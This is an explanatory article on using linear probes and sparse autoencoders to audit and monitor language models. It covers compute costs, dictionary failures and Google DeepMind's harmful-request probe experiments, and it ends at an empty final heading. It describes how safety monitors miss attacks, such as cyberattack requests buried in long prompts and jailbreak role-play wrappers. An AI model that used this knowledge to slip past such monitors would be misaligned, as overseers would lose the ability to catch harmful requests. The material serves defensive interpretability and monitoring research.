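# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders in AI safety audits: what each costs and what each finds

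## How probes and sparse autoencoders read a model

A safety audit investigates whether an AI model has dangerous or undesired behaviours, knowledge or goals. Auditors do much of this work with black-box tools, which use only a language model's prompts and replies. White-box tools also use the model's internals, the numbers it computes while processing text. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are both white-box tools. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns one chosen concept from labelled examples. An SAE is a much larger network that learns a dictionary of concepts from unlabelled text, and people then have to work out what the entries mean.

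In a hypothetical audit, the auditor has three weeks and a fixed computing budget to examine a chat model before its release. The developer is especially worried that the model will help users break into computer networks, and its security staff can supply a few thousand labelled example requests, enough to train a probe for that harm. The developer also wants to know whether anything else is wrong with the model, but nobody can supply examples for that because nobody knows what to look for. This second question seems to call for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which would have to come out of the same budget, and researchers disagree about whether that is a good use of it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that they would give SAE research a lower priority.

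### Activations and directions

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both take a model's activations as input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, usually made up of thousands of numbers, which is the token's activation at that layer. Auditors mostly take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that layers read from and add to, so a vector from the middle of the stack contains the contributions of all the earlier layers.

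Reading a model's activations one at a time works poorly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small one-layer model and found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, an auditor should look for directions rather than individual neurons. Auditors can train a probe to find the direction for one concept, or an SAE to try to find the directions for all of them.

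### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an activation x by a weighted sum:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation x, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each number in x times its weight, and it measures how far the activation points along the direction w. The probe is also called a dense probe because it uses every dimension.

To train a probe, the auditor runs the labelled texts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b until the positive examples score high and the negative ones low. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and penalises confident mistakes most. The auditor also has to choose the layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations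 in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They chose layer 31 of 80 by testing layers on held-back training data.

A probe can score every token in a text, so it needs a pooling rule to reduce those scores to one value for the whole text. Mean pooling averages the token scores, max pooling keeps the highest, and last-token pooling uses only the final token, whose activation can draw on everything before it. Attention pooling learns which tokens matter. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a second trained vector rates every token, and the ratings become the weights in an average.

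The choice of pooling rule can decide whether a probe works at all, and the best rule depends on whether the harm is in a few words or spread through the whole text. If a message of 1,000 tokens contains a break-in request of ten tokens that score 6 each, and the other 990 score −1, max pooling gives 6 and mean pooling gives −0.93. With an alarm threshold of zero, only max pooling catches the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with cyberattack requests buried in very long prompts full of code. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of these attacks. A probe trained the same way, but pooled by taking the highest point of a moving average over the token scores, missed only 1.73%. However, false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. On the conversations that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the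 mean and attention rules generally did better than the maximum, probably because judging how much is at stake requires reading the whole conversation.

The last step is to set a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data, separate from the test data, by minimising a weighted sum of errors. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are very rare. An auditor who can read every alarm by hand might reasonably give missed attacks more weight than false alarms.

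### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a list z of latents, usually many more of them than x has dimensions. The function f sets negative values to zero, and in some designs it keeps only the K largest values. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. Each latent has its own direction, one column of W_dec, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus a constant. (Many papers call latents "features".) Training minimises

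loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active latents, weighted by λ. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Training uses no labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

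The reconstruction loses the rest of the variance. The SAE computes x̂ from x alone, so x̂ cannot contain any information about the text that x lacks, and in practice it contains less. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Position*, but they give this as one reason classifiers built on SAEs do worse than classifiers built on raw activations. The lost part does not look like plain noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size.

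Training produces unlabeled latents, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to explain them. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses a typical method. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent, they then showed a language model 40 snippets, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked it for an explanation. To score an explanation, a language model uses it to predict which other texts activate the latent. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the median score on a test of this kind was 0.71 out of 1 with ten snippets, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60, so more examples do not help much beyond a point. Explanations also tend to be too broad. *Scaling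 and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an "illusion" of interpretability, in which an explanation covers the texts that activate the latent but also many that do not.

A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, uses written descriptions instead of numbered latents. One adapted copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

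### Where the dictionary goes wrong

Even a latent with a good description can fire (take a value above zero) when its concept is absent, or fail to fire when the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues measured both errors on a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The latent was less reliable at firing when Arabic was present. In several examples, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired instead.

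Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that such gaps follow from the training objective. One SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that do, but not on "short", which had its own latent. If "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, using two separate latents for the word "short" gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that absorbs the "starts with S" direction, so the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on that word.

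The researchers confirmed the mechanism behind absorption in a toy model with four known concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept appeared only together with another, the latent for the more general concept stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on real language models, and on the first-letter task no latent did as well as an ordinary linear probe. An auditor could therefore rely on a latent labelled "deception" that fires on most lies but misses, for instance, lies about money, because a more specific latent fires on those instead, and the label would not reveal the gap.

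SAEs lack latents for some concepts that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept got a latent depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. They estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. In their largest SAE, 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. This matters for audits because a dangerous topic may well be rare. However, several latents can sometimes capture a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together pick out New York City.

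Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real language model, so it is hard to measure how much an SAE misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested SAEs on synthetic data made from concepts they had chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts while explaining about 71% of the variance. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than real data, but the result shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true concepts.

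### Probes built on latents

The two tools can also be combined in an SAE probe, a classifier trained on latents instead of raw activations. The probe is k-sparse if it may use only k of them. Before k-sparse probes were used with SAEs, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applied them to individual neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues encoded the labelled texts with the SAE, picked the k latents whose average values differed most between the two labels, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They mostly used k = 16 or 128.

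Here is a made-up example with four latents. The labels are "asks for help with a break-in" and "harmless".

| Latent | Average on break-in requests | Average on harmless requests | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer networks | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Entering without permission | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Polite phrasing | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Recipes | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With k = 1, the probe uses only the feature "entering without permission". With k = 2, it adds "polite phrasing", because the people who wrote the harmless examples happened to say please. Suppose training gives the score 2 × (entering) − 1 × (polite) − 1. A burglar's polite message with values of 2 for entering and 3.5 for politeness then scores −0.5, so the probe doesn't flag it.

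Politeness is a spurious correlation here, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the concept. A dense probe could pick up the same pattern, but an auditor couldn't easily spot it among thousands of weights. In the k-sparse probe, the auditor can read the word "polite" and fix the data. This readability is one of the two main attractions of SAE probes. The other was the hope that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn spurious correlations, though this example shows that a latent can also represent a spurious pattern.

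### Three jobs in an audit

The auditor in the opening example has up to three jobs, which put different demands on a tool. The first is to detect a known harm in a fixed collection of transcripts, with labelled examples to work from and time to check the alarms. The second is to monitor for the same harm once the model is in use. This is much harder because the classifier must use little enough compute to run on all traffic, false alarms affect real customers, and attackers change their wording to get past it. The third is to discover a problem that nobody has named.

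Peng and colleagues describe a concept as an input to detection, where the researcher specifies it beforehand ("does this text mention dogs?"), and as the output of discovery. A probe needs a labelled concept to start, so it can't do discovery on its own, while an SAE could in principle do all three jobs. They conclude that SAEs can lose to probes at detection and still be valuable for discovery. Their logic seems right, and it means that a result about one job should not settle the argument about another. But the defects above remain whatever the job, because a concept without its own latent is hard to find in a list of latents.

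### Measuring a detector

For detection and monitoring, two rates describe a classifier's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

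All of these figures depend on the test data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differ in kind from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of some texts and swapped historical figures for cartoon characters in others. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on sets that included real medical dialogues. Smith and colleagues explain why such tests matter. A probe can learn noise, which fails on any new data; spurious correlations, which work only on new data of the same kind; and the true signal, which works on all new data. Only an OOD test can distinguish the last two. For instance, a test set from the same writers would not have included the courteous burglar in the example above.

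A probe with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe catches 90% of the harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC is about 0.995. Each day it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. Raising the threshold until only 0.01% of harmless requests trigger an alarm cuts the false alarms to about 100 a day, but the probe then catches only about 46 of the 100 harmful requests.

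Real probes can do worse than this at strict thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they prompted or fine-tuned. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user. They propose using probes as a first filter instead, where a looser threshold is acceptable because an alarm only sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate check.

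## What each method costs, worked through on one model

A probe can serve as a first filter only because it takes almost no compute to run. This section calculates that compute for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and compares it with an SAE's. The model has about 9 billion parameters (trained weights) and 42 layers, and each activation in its residual stream is a vector of 3,584 numbers. Google DeepMind has published SAEs for every layer, including ones with 131,072 latents, the size used in the calculations below.

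### Running costs

A probe multiplies each of the 3,584 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 2 × 3,584 = 7,168 operations per token. An SAE latent starts with the same kind of weighted sum, and the encoder then sets low values to zero. One latent therefore takes about as many operations as one probe, and the whole encoder takes about as many as 131,072 probes.

| What runs on each token | Arithmetic | Operations |
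| --- | --- | --- |
| One probe | 2 × 3,584 | 7,168 |
| 20 chosen latents | 20 × 7,168 | 143,360 |
| Full SAE encoder | 131,072 × 7,168 | 0.94 billion |
| The model itself | 2 × 9 billion | 18 billion |

An auditor who already knows which 20 latents matter can skip the rest of the encoder and use only as much compute as 20 probes. This shortcut depends on the SAE's design. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used JumpReLU, in which each latent is zero below its own threshold, so its value doesn't depend on the other latents. In a design that keeps only the K largest values, the encoder has to compute every latent to find those K.

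Even the full encoder adds only about 5% to the model's computation if the auditor reads one layer. Reading the residual stream at all 42 layers would take about 39 billion operations per token, more than twice what the model uses. If Templeton and colleagues' estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet carried over to this model, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. An encoder of that size would take 7.2 trillion operations per token, 400 times as many as the model. An SAE of ordinary size therefore takes little computation to run at one layer, and most of the resources go into training it, describing its latents and keeping it up to date.

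### Training one SAE

Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs of this size on 8 billion tokens. For each token, the encoder and decoder together take about 1.9 billion operations, and working out how to adjust their weights takes roughly twice that number. The total is 5.6 billion operations per token, or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ for the whole run. With well-tuned code, the team could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours.

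Collecting the activations takes more computing than the training does. The model has to read the same 8 billion tokens, which takes around 7 × 10¹⁹ operations even when it stops at layer 20, about halfway up. At four bytes per number, the activations for a single layer take up 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or about 100 TiB (tebibytes, each about 1.1 terabytes). Each training run had to read them from disk at more than 1 GiB per second. The team stored the activations because it wanted to train several SAEs on each layer, with different levels of sparsity. It estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than generating them again.

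A day on eight chips would fit into a three-week audit, but larger SAEs trained for longer quickly need more compute. Templeton and colleagues found that the compute for an SAE scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps. In their experiments, the best use of a larger compute budget was to increase both, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster.

### What the open suites cost

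The published suites take so much compute and storage because they cover so much of each model. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, plus three layers of the 27B model. On the two smaller models, it has SAEs at three places in each layer: the residual stream, the output of attention (which moves information between tokens), and the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately). The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used more than 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and stored about 20 PiB of activations.

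*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. It also covers transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing an activation, and some tools that span several layers. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first suite, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. The technical paper gives no total for tokens or compute.

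An audit would need less than these totals. Lieberum and colleagues wanted complete coverage mainly to trace computations from layer to layer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using the SAEs on four layers of each model to find latents connected to a behaviour.

### A probe's bill

Smith and colleagues trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B using 4,046 labelled prompts, with another 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test. Storing one activation per training prompt takes 4,046 × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or 58 megabytes. Storing one for every token, at an assumed average of 200 tokens per prompt, takes about 12 gigabytes, which is still only around one ten-thousandth of what the SAE needed.

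Fitting the probe takes even less compute. With one activation per prompt, one pass of logistic regression over the training data takes roughly 58 million operations. A thousand passes take about as many operations as the model uses to process three tokens, so an auditor could try every layer in minutes. Nearly all of the cost is in the labels, and their price varies greatly. Smith and colleagues started from existing collections of harmful and harmless prompts, so they needed to write few themselves. For a harm that nobody has catalogued, experts might have to write and check thousands of examples.

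### When an SAE pays for itself

An SAE has a high fixed cost, but each further question about a known concept may then be cheap, because the auditor can look for a suitable latent instead of collecting labels. Let T be the cost of training the SAE, D the cost of describing its latents, P the cost of labelling and fitting one probe, and L the cost of finding and checking one latent. Both approaches cost the same after n* questions:

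n* = (T + D) / (P − L)

All prices here are illustrative. Training the SAE costs $15,000, mostly for an engineer's time. If a language model reads and writes 5,000 tokens to explain and score each latent, 131,072 latents take 655 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that costs about $3,300, and spot checks by people bring the total, D, to $5,000. For a probe, labelling 4,000 texts at 30 seconds each takes 33 hours, or $1,333 at $40 an hour, and fitting and testing bring the total, P, to $1,500. With the SAE, finding a latent and reading the texts on which it fires costs $250 per question. The SAE therefore costs $20,000 up front and saves $1,250 per question compared with a probe, so it pays for itself after 20,000 / 1,250 = 16 questions.

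| Situation | T + D | P | L | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own SAE, labels made by hand | $20,000 | $1,500 | $250 | 16 questions |
| Own SAE, labels written by a language model | $20,000 | $300 | $250 | 400 questions |
| Own SAE, labelled data already available | $20,000 | $150 | $250 | none |
| Public SAE with descriptions, labels made by hand | $500 | $1,500 | $250 | first question |

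The SAE never breaks even if checking a latent costs as much as building a probe, or more. This can happen even when labels are expensive, because an auditor needs labelled texts to measure how often a latent misses its concept. If the auditor labels the same 4,000 texts for this, L rises to $1,583, more than the price of the probe. The SAE saves money only if the auditor accepts a latent on weaker evidence or tests it on far fewer examples.

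The formula also assumes that the SAE has a latent for every question. If it has one for only a fraction h of questions, and the auditor builds a probe for the rest, the average saving per question falls from P − L to hP − L. With h = 0.6, roughly the share of London boroughs that had latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the break-even in the first row rises from 16 questions to 31. If h is 1/6 or lower, that row has no break-even point.

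In discovery there is nothing to label, so P is undefined and the SAE's cost can't be compared with a probe's. The auditor has to decide instead whether the SAE is worth its fixed cost compared with other ways of searching. Time also matters, and the team in one blinded audit, discussed later, left SAEs out because it had too little time.

### Public dictionaries and reuse

The easiest way to cut the fixed cost is to use an SAE someone else has trained. An auditor can load a public SAE with a few lines of code, as the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows, and browse its latents on the website Neuronpedia. Besides the Gemma suites, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 Small. These are all open models, so an auditor examining a company's unreleased model, as in the opening example, can use a public SAE only if the company built its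 model on one of them.

When developers update a model, the auditor has to update the probe or SAE too. For a probe, the auditor runs the same labelled texts through the new version and fits the weights again. An SAE may take more work, although the old one can remain partly useful. Lieberum and colleagues put reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version. The chat model's predictions were only slightly worse than with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs did less well on reconstruction error.

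Lieberum and colleagues suggest as an explanation that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses concepts it already has, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, reuse is riskiest for an auditor who wants to know what the extra training added, because the old SAE is most likely to lack the new concepts.

Training an existing SAE further on chat data is a fix that takes less compute than training a new one. Smith and colleagues found no systematic difference in performance between probes built on SAEs trained this way and probes built on SAEs trained from scratch on chat data. McDougall and colleagues made all of their chat SAEs by training existing ones further, using replies that the Gemma models had written to real users' prompts. The auditor still has to check whether the old descriptions fit the updated latents.

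### Reading neurons directly

Auditors could avoid training an SAE by using the model's own neurons, the hidden units of its MLPs, which the model already computes when it runs. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed uninterpretable, a view that several studies from 2026 challenge. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and uses them to trace how a model arrives at an output.

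In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons that look jumbled started with one pattern and grew to cover neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count.

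Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. AI agents ran experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each neuron. A language model given a description could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely close to the neuron's subject. An auditor would need to make closer distinctions, such as between a break-in request and a question about home security.

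Researchers at Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what they write to the residual stream. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to this stream, scaled by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

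This makes the neuron easier to understand, but it would still be a poor detector of password cracking because it would also activate during Bible study. The 1% figure describes a neuron's contribution in a single context. A detector also needs the neuron to be inactive in all other contexts, which is a stricter requirement.

An auditor who reads neurons still has to pay to have them described. Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 42 layers, or about 602,000 in total. If an agent spent 50 cents on each one (an assumed price), describing them all would cost about $300,000, far more than the SAE in the example above. The auditor would have to describe only the neurons that respond to the texts of interest, and there may be many of those. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its prediction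 error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number ranged from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The largest model therefore needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, whereas the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were trained with a target of at most about 150 active latents at a given layer.

Some researchers doubt that the new work changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton was talking about understanding a model completely, which an auditor looking for one kind of harm may not need to do.

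For that narrower job, the most useful evidence comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which directly tests neurons as detectors. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor without labels could reasonably start with neurons and train a probe when the errors matter.

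## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests and its 2025 decision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared a dense probe with SAE probes on requests with harmful intent. The dense probe performed better, which was one of several reasons the team cut back its SAE research in 2025.

### Why the team chose this task

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging its progress mainly by how well an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. The team considered this a mistake in Google DeepMind's December 2025 strategy post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its SAEs had improved on the measure, but nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller reconstruction error was.

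Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a practical task to compare SAEs with well-built alternatives. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. Even a failure would be useful, because researchers could test later SAEs on the same task.

The Google DeepMind team wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside the field, and gave SAEs a chance of performing best. Detecting harmful requests clearly met the first two conditions. The team expected a dense probe to do at least as well as an SAE probe on data similar to the training data, because the dense probe learns directly from the labels. They thought SAEs might have the advantage out of distribution.

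This hope was based on the number of weights. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights and a constant to adjust, and the team had about 4,000 training examples. With so few examples per weight, a linear classifier can almost always separate two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a dense probe has learned the concept. A probe on 20 latents has only 21 numbers to adjust, so it is much less able to fit the training data by combining many weak chance correlations.

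The team also assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts. Some, such as danger or violence, would be part of the harm itself, while others would only tend to accompany it, such as the wording typical of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). If the SAE had a latent or a small cluster of latents for each concept, a sparse probe could pick out those latents and ignore coincidental correlations.

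### The data and the probes

The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a published collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The labels were based on the user's intent regardless of the model's reply, so a request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

Smith and colleagues then made both harmful and harmless prompts harder to recognise. They added jailbreaks to harmful requests, mostly by asking the model to play a role. They also made some prompts harmless while keeping the dangerous text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. A probe that had learned only dangerous vocabulary would wrongly flag these prompts.

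The OOD set came from other sources: a second collection of harmful requests called AdvBench, an internal chat dataset, and a benchmark of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The researchers used four jailbreaks and two of the harmless rewordings in training, and kept two more of each for the OOD test. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. The OOD set had 3,850 prompts, nearly as many as the training set.

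The researchers took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the layer that gave the most reliable results. Max pooling generally worked best, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well. They suspect that information about harm is concentrated at that token.

For the SAE probes, the DeepMind team tried values of k from 1 to 50 and chose the latents in two ways. One was the comparison of averages that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The other was a regression that penalises large weights, which pushes most weights to zero, followed by a second fit using only the remaining latents. The two methods gave similar results.

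After disappointing early results, the team suspected that its SAEs were the cause. It had trained the published SAEs for the chat model on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies, so they might have lacked latents for concepts that matter in chat. The team therefore trained them further on chat data. It also tried resetting some latents to free them for new concepts, and adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data, but neither change made a clear difference.

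### The dense probe transferred better

The dense probe made almost no errors, even on the out-of-distribution data. The table shows its AUROC and how much performance dropped when the team instead trained the same kind of probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Smith and colleagues do not name the measure for these drops, but it is presumably AUROC too.

| Input to the dense probe | Training data | New data of the same kind | OOD data |
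| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original SAE | 0.0009 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction, SAE trained further on chat data | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. The extra chat training improved the best single latent considerably, and in some cases that latent came close to the dense probe on the out-of-distribution data.

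Probes on several latents did better. Five latents brought performance most of the way to the dense probe's, and with about 20 the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on new data of the same kind. On the OOD data, however, it was distinctly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chat data helped here too, but overall closed only about half of the gap.

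The reconstruction results suggest that the limit on the number of latents was only part of the problem. A dense probe on a reconstruction can use every dimension, but its AUROC still fell by 0.048 on the OOD data. At an AUROC of 0.999, a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 random pairs. A drop of 0.048 raises that to about 49.

On prompts like those the probe was trained on, the loss was only 0.0018. The SAE therefore discards or distorts information that barely affects the probe's performance on those prompts but does affect it on new kinds of prompts.

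### The question-mark latent

The latents did help with checking the data. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and found that one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then checked the prompts and saw that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them all before the final comparison.

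An invented example shows how much such an artefact can inflate a score. Suppose 60% of the harmless training prompts are questions and none of the harmful ones are. If a classifier only checks for question marks, it would rank the harmful prompt above the harmless one in 60% of pairs and score the two equally in the other 40%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, even though it does not detect harm. On new data in which 60% of both classes are questions, its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

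Cleaning the data also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same artefact. The SAE therefore contributed to the dense probe's out-of-distribution score, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read the prompts by hand.

Other methods can find such artefacts, though. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by reading the texts on which a linear probe scored highest. Because the fault is in the data, an auditor who prefers to use latents could run the labelled texts through a public model with a public SAE, and would not need an SAE for the model under audit.

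The question-mark latent is also a problem for the team's original argument. It was easy to understand and among the best single latents, so a probe limited to a few latents would probably have included it early. Having few weights protects a probe against fitting many faint coincidences, but it can still rely on a strong coincidence that a single latent captures.

### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues considered four reasons why the sparse probes transferred badly. One is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE, with one latent for each concept the model uses, would then produce a poor sparse probe. Being unable to isolate such an important concept would be a fundamental problem for SAEs. Another is that harmful intent may be a vague category that depends on the labelers' values, though this would make it surprising that a linear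 probe did so well on prompts from other sources.

The single-latent results are some evidence against this explanation. In some cases the best latent performed nearly as well as the dense probe, which would be unlikely if recognising harmful intent took dozens of separate concepts.

Another possibility is that the SAE learned the right concepts badly, which absorption could cause. Or the SAE might lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe had to approximate them with the latents it had. The losses on reconstructions support both explanations but do not distinguish between them. Further training on chat data recovered only 0.009 of the 0.048 lost, so a lack of chat examples was probably not the main cause.

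The last explanation is that an SAE may represent spurious patterns as well as the true signal, in which case using a sparse probe would not favour the signal. The question-mark latent is a clear example. However, the team had already removed the artefacts it knew about, so any that still hurt the sparse probes must have gone unnoticed.

Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes were at work. Better training might fix badly learned or missing concepts, but a concept that doesn't break down into a few parts would remain a problem for any SAE. An auditor could deal with spurious patterns by reading through the chosen latents and deleting the suspicious ones. The team had in effect done this when it cleaned the data, which helped both kinds of probe. In a public exchange covered in a later section, the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks argued that probes with hand-vetted latents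 would be a fairer test of interpretability.

### How much the test can show

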